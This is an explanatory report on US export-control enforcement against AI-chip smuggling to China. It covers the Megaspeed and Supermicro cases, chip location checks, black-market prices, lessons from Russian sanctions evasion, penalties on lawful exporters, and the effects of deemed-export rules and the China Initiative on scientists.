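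Singapore began investigating Megaspeed on its own initiative in February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers, according to *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), published by its Ministry of Home Affairs. BIS inspected the company on 24 June 2025 with Alice Huang, then its chief executive, present. Police interviewed her and took her passport the same day. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence of an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly supplying inaccurate information, let her leave and barred her from returning.

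The investigation of Megaspeed and six people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. The ministry also says that Supermicro, a supplier relevant to the inquiry, cooperated only to a limited extent, and that repeated requests to American authorities for help brought little. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls as such, but it does prosecute buyers who lie to obtain servers. On that basis it charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026. One of them, an executive at Aperia Group accused of misrepresentation to obtain Nvidia servers that then went to China, pleaded not guilty (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*).

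Neither Singapore nor the United States had announced charges over Megaspeed by early December 2026. Testifying to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told its chairman, Tim Scott, that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. Huang said he did not recall anyone in the federal government questioning him about smuggling, and that to his knowledge no law-enforcement agency had asked him to preserve records. Scott had demanded in his opening statement that Nvidia preserve records.

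McGuire's main complaint is that Huang did not say how many chips went to Megaspeed. A senator is also demanding the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned Nvidia (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). The letters matter because criminal charges depend on what a seller knew, and Huang said in his written statement that Nvidia did not knowingly sell to anyone who diverted its chips (summarised in CBS News, 2026, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*).

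### What exposed the schemes

When it announced the Janford, Houston and Supermicro cases, the Justice Department did not disclose what first alerted agents. In the Janford case, agents stopped two shipments after two others had got through. In Houston, federal authorities detained equipment, and Yuan allegedly discussed a story to get it released. Agents searched the ALX office and took phones with messages about shipping through Malaysia, according to the Justice Department. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), its announcement of Lui's arrest, the FBI thanked private-sector partners, which may mean that a company reported him.

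Prosecutors allege that the ALX exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025 and the Janford conspiracy from September 2023 to November 2025. A scheme that lasts more than two years has made many shipments without being detected, which is consistent with a low risk of detection per shipment.

The Supermicro case is the best test of the argument that a smuggling scheme's size leads to its detection. The front company's growing orders prompted the manufacturer's compliance staff to put holds on shipments and begin audits, but Liaw and Chang allegedly worked from inside the manufacturer to get the holds lifted. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes a "friendly" auditor and false leases that made the front company appear to have room for all the machines. For the August 2025 audit, the group allegedly filled a warehouse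 with thousands of non-working replicas, then prepared some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras filmed the preparations, and prosecutors filed the indictment three months later.

An inspector who checks boxes and serial numbers can therefore find that everything matches the paperwork. A better inspection would require switching the machines on or arriving without warning. BIS also has limited money and access. Congress gave it about $235 million for 2026, including the 23 per cent increase, to cover licensing and rule-writing as well as enforcement. The servers that allegedly went to China through one front company in a few weeks were worth more than twice that. Abroad, the agency may depend on the cooperation of the people it inspects. The Megaspeed visit, for example, was voluntary.

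### Buying inside the United States

Some Chinese-owned firms could buy AI chips without a foreign front company, because export controls apply when goods leave the country and American rules do not prohibit selling the chips to a Chinese-owned company inside the United States. McGuire gives the example of Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, previously one of its main suppliers.

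In such a chain, a company that sells chips to the affiliate breaks no rule. The affiliate may not break one either if its customer is a Singapore company whose paperwork is in order. An offence occurs only when the chips move on to China, and by then they may be three sales away from the manufacturer. This helps explain why even a very large scheme can leave prosecutors without an obvious defendant. Since November 2026 an export to Singapore has needed a licence unless the buyer has an American headquarters or parent, but the domestic sale still does not need one.

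### Checking where a chip is

Replica servers would not pass a check on the location of the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to be fitted, before export, with a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved somewhere unauthorised or tampered with.

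One way to do this relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random question, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Nothing travels faster than about 300,000 kilometres a second, so

distance ≤ 300,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little because networks are often slow, and a chip with no internet connection gives no reply.

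Supporters of remote location checks can point to both of the largest schemes. With such checks, nobody could have passed off a warehouse of dummies as 2,000 working servers, and Nvidia or BIS could have checked the location of all of Megaspeed's processors in an afternoon. The checks are also cheap compared with sending officers abroad, and they would come close to the random inspections that would allow BIS to estimate its detection rate.

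Nvidia has objected above all to "kill switches", hardware that would let someone disable a chip remotely, as The Decoder reported in its coverage of the ALX case. Any hidden control is a target for hackers, and foreign customers may prefer a Chinese chip to an American one that the US government can query. A location check does not have to include a shutdown function, but these customers might reasonably doubt that one would never be added. Location checks would also not help against firms that rent chips abroad, and a smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could answer the check from another place.

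Ordinary owners would be affected mainly when their chips don't reply. A hospital may keep its servers off the internet for privacy, a university may move a machine to another campus, and a small firm may sell its old ones. Suppose smugglers have diverted 3 per cent of a million exported chips, and all the diverted chips stop replying. If 1 per cent of honestly held chips are also not replying at any moment, about three-quarters of the chips that don't reply are smuggled. If the rate among honestly held chips is 5 per cent, the smuggled share falls to 38 per cent, and 48,500 honestly held chips are under suspicion.

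That is still a much better ratio than a filter achieves when it looks for 100 malicious users in a million. The response to a silent chip matters more, because a phone call from the supplier is a minor burden but a refusal of further sales could ruin a small data centre. The definition of a covered chip also matters. The 2023 export thresholds covered a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, so a location requirement with the same thresholds could extend to hobbyists.

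### Large and small defendants

Prosecutors have charged senior people at large companies, not only small brokers. Liaw helped found Supermicro in 1993, sat on its board and was close to its chief executive, according to Fortune (2026). The company's shares fell about 12 per cent in after-hours trading on the day of his arrest. Chang ran Supermicro's Taiwan office, and Yuan headed the American subsidiary of a large Beijing firm.

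It is closer to the truth for convictions. The guilty pleas that the Justice Department and EconoTimes describe came from Hsu, his company Hao Global, and Sun. The US attorney quoted in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) called Hao Global a shell with virtually no assets, and Sun was an outside fixer. Liaw's trial could change this. Chang's case shows the limits of prosecutors' reach, since he is still at large even though they know his name, his former employer and the country where he lives.

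In the accounts of these cases, that shell is the only company to have pleaded guilty. Supermicro pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the accused employees deceived it. Nvidia is not a defendant either. Leaving the two companies uncharged may be correct, because a company whose staff lied to its compliance team is partly a victim. But it also means that a large manufacturer can collect the revenue from diverted servers and lose little unless prosecutors can prove what it knew. Civil penalties require less proof, and BIS has settled with bigger companies in other export cases.

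None of the 13 people facing American charges is a buyer in China. The FBI alleges that Lui sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government itself. If that is right, Lui's arrest has deprived the Chinese government of a supplier.

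## What trade controls cost evaders and lawful firms

A Chinese buyer whose supplier is arrested can usually find another at a higher price. Trade controls thus resemble a tax on evasion, except that smugglers and brokers collect the money instead of a government. Lawful firms also lose customers because of the controls and can face penalties for honest mistakes.

### What smuggled chips sell for

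In June 2023 two vendors in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics district offered A100 chips for $20,000 each, double the usual price, according to The Japan Times (2023). Epoch AI lists both the maker's price and the resale price for two later deals. In one, about 2,000 H100s worth $50 million sold for $103 million, about 2.1 times the maker's price. In the other, 4,800 worth $180 million sold for $230 million, about 1.3 times the maker's price. The buyers paid similar amounts per chip, roughly $51,500 and $47,900, and a third order on the list works out at $50,000 per chip.

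Computing with smuggled chips was sometimes cheap. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* describes a Financial Times report that Nvidia's high-end chips cost less to access in China than in the United States, despite the Biden administration's controls. This was no longer true in 2026. The table shows the price over time of a server with eight B300s, which are among Nvidia's most advanced chips.

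| Date | Price in China | Price in the US | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 to $550,000 | 2 to 2.8 |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | $570,000 to $680,000 (implied) | 5 to 6 |

The first two rows come from *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The third comes mainly from *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), and the last from *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The figures are traders' quotes rather than recorded sales, and the November figure is the top of a range.

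Reuters' sources gave enforcement as one reason for the rise, citing the March prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened investigations, which closed routes that traders had relied on. But Chinese demand was also climbing, and Chinese models' share of global usage rose from 5 to 32 per cent in the year to March 2026. Beijing added to the shortage by blocking imports of the H200, a chip that Washington had approved for sale. The premium reflects all these pressures, so it overstates the effect of American enforcement alone.

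The November remote-access rule cannot explain most of the later rise either. One week before BIS announced the rule, the price was already $2.8 million, about three-quarters of the way through the increase since June (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Nvidia had also already set its overseas cloud partners a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota, which would have pushed some Chinese customers from renting back towards buying.

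The rule had a clearer effect outside China. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Data centres in Asia looked for American tenants, and rental prices dipped. B300s were becoming easier to find elsewhere in Asia while their price in China was at its highest.

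That gap also encourages smuggling. Someone who buys a server for $600,000 and sells it in China for $3 million has $2.4 million to cover bribes, freight, false papers and the risk of prison. If anyone could enter the trade, competition would push the premium down until it roughly matched those costs. A premium that stays very high therefore suggests that smuggling has become costly or that few people can still do it, in which case those few may be making more money than ever.

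### Which buyers pay the premium

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At the price in the Supermicro case, about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, these would have cost roughly $11.7 billion. Selling them at 1.3 to 2 times that price would have added roughly $3.5 billion to $11.7 billion. Much of this extra money probably stayed in China with resellers, so it was a cost to Chinese AI developers but not entirely to China.

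Prices also rose steeply at the bottom of the market. Servers built on the A100, a chip from 2020, went from about 200,000 to as much as 600,000 yuan in roughly half a year. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, rose from about 50,000 to as much as 130,000 yuan, and traders found customers for modified gaming cards. Reuters' sources said companies that could not afford to buy a B300 server were considering renting one for up to 190,000 yuan a month. Three years' rent at that rate would nearly equal the April purchase price.

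Large technology companies can absorb such prices or, as many do for fear of US sanctions, avoid owning Nvidia hardware. Start-ups and university groups have fewer choices, so the controls may slow small Chinese developers more than the state-backed laboratories that most worry US officials.

### Russia after 2022

A Shenzhen vendor quoted in Stan's article also sells Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians. Russia is the better place to study evasion, because most of its imports pass through customs offices that publish figures. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and others restricted exports ranging from semiconductors to ski suits.

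Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, used monthly trade records from January 2017 to December 2023. They combined three comparisons, setting trade before the sanctions against trade after them, Russia and its neighbours against the rest of the world, and sanctioned goods against other goods. A general boom in Kyrgyz imports would not be mistaken for evasion, because it would raise sales of both sanctioned and ordinary goods. An extra rise in sanctioned goods alone would probably be a sign of evasion.

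EU and UK exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, which share a customs union with Russia, grew 25 to 45 per cent more than exports of other goods. New routes appeared within two to four months. About half of the extra trade never reached the country named on the paperwork. A lorry bound for the Kyrgyz Republic has to cross Russia, and its cargo could stay there. For one category of vehicle parts, Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic had recorded about as many imports as European exporters declared, but in 2022 they recorded only 30 per cent of the declared amount.

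Yet this rerouting replaced less than 10 per cent of the lost direct exports to Russia overall. But it replaced more than half of the loss in over 450 product lines, and more than all of it for laptops. Small, standard goods with many sellers seem to have been easy to replace. Military goods were rerouted too. Scheckenhofer et al. (2025) calculate that Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan were 8 percentage points more likely than neutral countries to re-export them to Russia after the war began.

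China and Turkey did more to fill the gap, by selling directly to Russia, so its supply of the most important parts mostly held up even though European exports collapsed. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (KSE Institute, Kyiv School of Economics, 2024) puts Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", the kinds of parts that turn up in its weapons, at about $8.8 billion for the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 per cent below the level before the sanctions.

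The average price of EU exports to Russia rose 11 per cent relative to trends elsewhere, and the price of goods that Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic sent on to Russia rose about 70 per cent. The 70 per cent rise is a mark-up of about 1.7 times, within the range of Epoch AI's two deals. Some of the increase reflects a change in the mix of goods, because buyers could replace cheap generic products with Chinese ones but kept importing the expensive ones.

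Intermediaries earned a good deal from the rerouted trade. In 2022 the extra trade from advanced economies through Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic equalled 8 to 11 per cent of each country's annual output, though only the fees and margins were income. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* calls these sales a rounding error for German and Italian exporters and concludes that a ban would do little harm to growth in either country. A ban would hurt lawful importers in the Caucasus and Central Asia more, because few land routes from Europe avoid both Russia and Iran, and Armenia has difficult relations with some of its neighbours.

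### Why banks were a useful target

In the same study, rerouting was much weaker in goods that usually trade on a letter of credit, and one method of estimation showed no statistically significant rerouting in them. With a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay, the seller's bank confirms the promise, and both banks have to check who the customers are. This suggests that pressure may work where banks check customers, but the evidence is indirect because Chupilkin and colleagues knew how often each type of product relied on letters of credit, not whether a particular shipment did.

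Banks and front companies have very different incentives. Suppose a bank earns $2 million a year from trade with Russia and $300 million from business that depends on access to US dollars. Even a 1 per cent chance of losing that access has an expected cost of $3 million, so the bank should turn the Russian trade away. A front company that opened last month can close and reopen under another name. In the earlier model, the bank faces a much larger penalty than the front company, and enforcers can always reach it.

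On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order that allowed the Treasury to sanction foreign banks for significant transactions involving Russia's military industry. Banks in China and Turkey began to delay or refuse payments, and both countries' exports to Russia were lower in early 2024 than a year earlier. Much of this effect came from the threat of sanctions, since banks pulled back before the Treasury had penalised any of them under the order. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues estimate that uncertainty about future sanctions can significantly increase the effect of sanctions on trade.

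The effect faded, though, as traders found smaller banks and payment agents willing to take the risk, and Chinese exports to Russia for all of 2024 were slightly higher than in 2023. Pressure on shippers had also had some effect earlier. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) through Russia in February 2023, the amount that disappeared on the way fell relative to other goods. The evidence that banks are the better target is the limited rerouting of goods financed by letters of credit and the speed of the 2024 retreat, but neither directly compares pressure on banks with pressure on shippers.

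Nvidia is the nearest thing to a bank for AI chips. It supplies nearly everyone, has a great deal to lose and can refuse a customer without a court order. It sets the quota for cloud partners and has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The halt probably blocks more smuggling than an arrest does, but it also leaves lawful buyers in those countries without servers.

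### Penalties for honest mistakes

Unlike a prosecutor, BIS can impose a penalty without showing that the exporter knew of the rule or meant to break it. The rationale for this strict liability is that exporters are best placed to check their own sales, and that a government could rarely prove what a company knew or intended.

Two of the 2026 settlements illustrate this. Coastal PVA Technology of California sold cleaning brushes used in chip manufacturing to plants of SMIC, China's leading chip maker, which is on the Entity List, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks. The brushes were in the lowest category of control and could go to most customers without a licence. A senior executive told BIS that the firm had not known that sales to SMIC needed one. The Chinese subsidiary of Exyte, a German company, moved goods within China without realising that American law could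 apply to a delivery between two Chinese addresses.

BIS's guidelines roughly halve the starting penalty for a firm that voluntarily discloses a violation. But the firm has to discover the violation before BIS does, which requires keeping records and having someone review them. Coastal had no formal export procedures when it made the sales, and it gave its explanation only after BIS contacted it. Firms that already have a compliance department therefore benefit most from the reduction.

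The legal maximum per violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater, so it also weighs more heavily on small sales. The fixed amount applies to any sale worth less than about $187,000. The maximum is 37 times the value of a $10,000 box of brushes but twice the value of a $10 million machine. BIS starts its penalty calculation far below the maximum in cases it does not consider egregious, which reduces the difference but leaves a small exporter dependent on the agency's judgement.

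### Who has paid

| Company | Size | Conduct | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence Design Systems, July 2025 | Revenue about $4.6 billion | Supplied chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | $95 million penalty and $45 million forfeited |
| Exyte, January 2026 | International builder of chip factories | Subsidiary's dealings with SMIC | $1.5 million |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Revenue about $28 billion | Shipped chip-making machines to SMIC through South Korea | $252 million |
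| Coastal PVA, April 2026 | Specialist supplier | Sold brushes to SMIC | More than $1.5 million |

Solventum, a Minnesota health-care company with revenue of more than $8 billion, also settled for more than $1.5 million in March 2026. The Cadence amounts come from Morrison Foerster. Cadence also pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Large companies can therefore be convicted of export offences, although none has been in the chip-smuggling cases.

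Cadence and Applied Materials account for about 99 per cent of the dollar value of these penalties, but Applied Materials paid less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue and Cadence about 3 per cent. If Coastal had annual revenue of $20 million, its penalty was at least 7.5 per cent of that, for goods far less sensitive than chip-making machines.

Applied Materials had more warning than the smaller firms. In September 2020 BIS told the company by letter that certain sales to SMIC needed a licence, and three months later it put SMIC on the Entity List. Applied Materials feared that waiting for licences could put $1 billion a year of business at risk. It began building ion implanters, machines that alter silicon by firing charged atoms into it, partly in the United States and finishing them in South Korea. It reasoned that substantial work abroad made the machines foreign, but that test exists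 in tariff law, not in export controls. *(Don’t Be) Too Clever by Half* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy BRG, treats heavy dependence on one sensitive customer as a risk in itself, because it tempts managers to accept convenient readings of the law.

The penalty was the second largest BIS had ever imposed. Fisher-Owens, the export-control specialist whom Kharon interviewed, thinks the amount partly reflects a belief that big companies ignore small penalties. Whether it would deter a company that knowingly broke the rules depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a manufacturer keeps 40 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs, and the penalty is twice the value of the sale. By Becker's reasoning, an illegal sale is profitable on average if the chance of a penalty is below 20 per cent. Legal fees, bad publicity and the possible loss of export rights lower that threshold,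 and a large listed company has more to lose from them than a front company.

Fisher-Owens says that until recently, careful exporters could require Chinese distributors to name the final customers. In 2026 Beijing told Chinese businesses to ignore certain American sanctions, and some distributors may now refuse to name them. An exporter that cannot learn who will use its goods has to give up the sale or risk a penalty for a customer it never knew about.

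### Customers that lawful suppliers lose

Penalties are a small part of what trade controls cost lawful firms. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. They compared the change in each supplier's share price around the announcement with the change expected from movements in the wider market. The average affected supplier lost about 2.5 per cent of its market value, and total losses were about $130 billion.

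These suppliers also borrowed less from banks, earned lower profits and employed fewer people. They became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers whom the controls did not cover, and the study found no sign that they made up for this with new customers at home or in friendly countries. Losing these lawful sales hurt both the suppliers and their customers. Exporters to Russia showed similar caution. EU and UK exports of products that resembled sanctioned ones also fell, though four to five times less sharply than exports of the sanctioned products. Dental X-ray machines, for example, were legal to sell but industrial ones were not, and some exporters may have decided that proving the difference was not worth the trouble. Others may have left Russia by choice.

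The $130 billion is more than 300 times the total of the five settlements, but it measures investors' expectations over many years of announcements, not cash. Part of it is also an intended cost of the policy, since restricting sales to a Chinese company is bound to cost that company's suppliers money. The study covers only companies with traded shares, which leaves out most small firms.

### Does the smallest firm pay most?

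*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much of the wage bill at American workplaces went on complying with government rules in general from 2002 to 2014. It combines records of the jobs at each workplace with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. The average was 1.34 per cent. The share was low in the smallest workplaces, peaked at around 500 employees and then declined, whereas a fixed cost should take up the largest share of income in the smallest firms.

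Compliance costs relative to firm size peak among mid-sized firms, partly because many American rules exempt small employers, while larger companies can spread the same specialists over more work.

This seriously weakens the claim that regulation always hits the smallest firms hardest, but export controls may not follow the same pattern. American export law has no general exemption for small sellers, and Coastal needed a licence to sell to SMIC just as Applied Materials did. The study also counts only the wages of a firm's own staff, so it would miss the outside lawyers and screening software that a ten-person company is more likely to pay for.

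There is little direct evidence on small exporters. According to the Census Bureau, about 97 per cent of American exporters are small or medium-sized firms, with fewer than 500 employees, and they sell about a third of the country's goods exports by value. Most of what they sell needs no licence. The most exposed firms are those whose products can be sold to almost anyone except a few hundred listed customers, because they have the least reason to think that export law applies to them. Some find out when BIS writes to them, while others hear about the rules in time and stop selling to China altogether.

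## Scientists and universities under export-control enforcement

A professor can break an export rule without shipping anything, just by answering a student's question. American law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's models applied the same idea to AI. According to BIS's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*, the person's country is determined by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents, so a Chinese doctoral student with a green card may read a document that a Chinese classmate on a student visa may not.

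### What a professor may share

Most university work is exempt from the rule because it is fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Ordinary teaching is exempt too. The Department of Commerce tells professors in a brochure that they need no licence to teach a graduate course on making very fast chips to a class with many foreign students.

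Suppose a microbiologist supervises a Chinese student on a visa. They are studying a pathogen on the export-control list and plan to publish the results.

| What the professor does | Is a licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the student work in a high-security laboratory and handle the pathogen | No | Access to a room or a material does not release technology |
| Teaches the student to run a controlled fermenter | No | Controlled "use" technology must cover installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing as well as operating |
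| Explains how to grow the pathogen, using published methods and the group's own findings | No | The methods are public, and the findings come from fundamental research |
| Passes on a company's secret production method, supplied on condition that nobody publishes it | Possibly | The method is proprietary, even if the project is not |
| Posts a sample to a partner university abroad | Possibly, depending on the country | The exemption covers technology and software, not materials |

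The exemption therefore covers the results of research but not all of its inputs. A computer science group can probably train Chinese students on chip designs it means to publish, but it may need a licence to show them a confidential design lent by a chip maker. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* tells staff that most of the university's research involves no deemed exports, but asks them to contact the research office if unsure. Answering those questions is another burden that falls more heavily on a small college than on a large university.

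### A professor who did share controlled work

J. Reece Roth taught electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and part-owned Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company. The company had an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to control the flight of small military drones. A federal appeals court upheld Roth's conviction in *USA v. John Roth, et al* (Sixth Circuit, 2011). According to the opinion, he knew from the type of funding that export controls applied, and he signed a subcontract that acknowledged them.

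The project at first kept Roth's two research assistants apart. The American worked on the controlled data at the company, while Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen, worked at the university without it. Roth thought this unnecessary, and Dai eventually gained access to the weekly reports. When Roth proposed an Iranian student as Dai's replacement, his business partner objected, and Roth turned to the university for support. But its export-control officer concluded that the data were controlled and warned him not to take any work from the current phase on his upcoming trip to China. He went in May 2006 with project material in a printed report and on a flash drive. His laptop also held a separate proposal to a Defense Department research agency, with export-controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but he had Dai send him a paper with controlled data through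 a Chinese professor's email address.

A jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of illegal export, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. In *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, Air Force historian Kidwell calls this the first conviction for a deemed export. Prosecutors used the Arms Export Control Act, which covers military items, rather than the Commerce Department's rules, but both treat giving technical data to a foreigner as an export wherever it happens.

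The judge told the jurors that they could not convict Roth if he had only been careless or had believed in good faith that his conduct was lawful. The repeated warnings made his knowledge fairly easy to prove. A professor who asked nobody for advice would leave less evidence of what they knew. This gives scientists a reason not to ask, even though the system relies on them to do so. The criminal standard does not apply in BIS's civil cases, where an honest mistake like Coastal PVA's can lead to a penalty.

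### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter economic espionage and the theft of American technology for China's benefit. *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) counts 148 individual defendants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that prosecutors brought criminal charges against about two dozen academic scientists, which would be roughly one defendant in six. The best-known cases against academics concerned what they had told the government about their Chinese ties, often on applications for research grants, so prosecutors did not have to show that any controlled technology had been transferred.

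Several of these cases failed. Agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later the government dropped all the charges, admitting it could no longer meet its burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice "China Initiative" Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. Anming Hu was acquitted in September 2021 because prosecutors could not show that he had misled NASA, according to NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. But a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard nanotechnology professor, that December, according to The Michigan Star's *DOJ Kills the China Initiative*.

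A study for the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, examined prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. Only 3 per cent of the economic-espionage cases involved university workers, against 23 per cent for the technology industry and 21 per cent for manufacturing, according to MIT Technology Review. More than 20 per cent of defendants of Chinese descent were never convicted of any crime, compared with 11 per cent of those of Western descent, according to the South China Morning Post's *US espionage prosecutions ‘discriminatory’ against Chinese and Asian defendants*. The gap is consistent with prosecutors charging people of Chinese descent on weaker evidence, but does not prove it, because defendants may escape conviction for other reasons. The Justice Department issued press releases about 83 per cent of the defendants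 of Chinese heritage and 51 per cent of those with Western names, so defendants of Chinese heritage were more likely to have their names publicised, even if they were later cleared.

The department ended the programme in February 2022. Olsen (2022), the head of its National Security Division, announced this in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats*. He maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but accepted that grouping them under a "China" label had helped create a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He had also heard from academics that the grant cases were frightening scientists. His division would now supervise such cases and weigh the evidence of intent, whether the false statement mattered, and the connection to national or economic security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected past omissions would be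 less likely to face criminal charges.

### Scientists whom nobody charged

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Chen was still under indictment when the survey began, and the programme had just closed when it ended. Of those surveyed, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Of those who wanted to avoid applying, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to want to avoid federal grants.

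These figures are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. The survey did not use a random sample, and the researchers ran it on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's case. They warn that the choice of respondents, and respondents' wish to give expected answers, would exaggerate the programme's effect. Respondents also blamed anti-Asian hate and violence for feeling unsafe almost as often (65 per cent) as they blamed government investigations (67 per cent). The survey measured intentions to leave, not departures. The same study also tracked affiliations in more than 2.3 million papers and found that returns to China sped up after 2018 in most fields, though they had already been rising steadily for years.

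Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, measured what scientists produced. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, began asking universities about grant holders who might have hidden foreign support. The study followed 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. It compared their output before and after the investigations began:

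effect = (change for scientists with China ties) − (change for the others)

The study compared the change for scientists with China ties with the change for other scientists, which removes whatever affected both groups, such as a general slowdown in publishing. It measured citations in logarithms, so a small difference is roughly a percentage. Citations to papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, fell by 0.97 for scientists with China ties and by 0.88 for the others, mainly because newer papers have had less time to attract citations. The difference of 0.09 is a relative loss of about 9 per cent. After adjusting for earlier productivity and ethnicity, the study estimated the loss at about 10 per cent for citations and only 2 per cent for the number of papers.

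The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money or on Chinese partners. Both facts suggest that the investigations caused it, although the study could not completely rule out an effect from China's pandemic policies. The study also could not establish whether the papers had become weaker or other scientists had become less willing to cite them.

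By July 2021 the known NIH investigations had involved 214 scientists, 90 per cent of them over Chinese resources or activities. Even if all 214 had China ties, they would make up only 0.6 per cent of the group with such ties, far too few to explain most of the loss. Universities with publicly reported investigations did no worse than others. Most of the loss therefore seems to have fallen on people the NIH never investigated. In interviews with 12 scientists, some said they had to choose between federal money and Chinese colleagues, because any reporting error on a joint project might invite scrutiny. Two had lost NIH funding for several years as a direct result of the investigations, and one of them had all but closed the laboratory.

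*Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the politicisation of health research, quotes NIH director Monica Bertagnolli as acknowledging that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian colleagues.

### The case for scrutiny

Supporters of tougher enforcement can point to real thefts. Olsen cited four recent prosecutions for espionage involving China, and agents caught stealing everything from advanced semiconductor technology to seeds developed for pharmaceutical use. The Justice Department reported in 2020 that about 80 per cent of its economic-espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, though that figure partly reflects where investigators chose to look. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes insiders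 as the most damaging channel for Chinese espionage, including people recruited through Chinese government talent programmes such as Thousand Talents. Few of the insiders in the Committee of 100's study worked at universities, but a scientist with a secret foreign employer is unlikely to face an espionage charge if the work is publishable. Funders rely mainly on disclosure rules to learn of such jobs.

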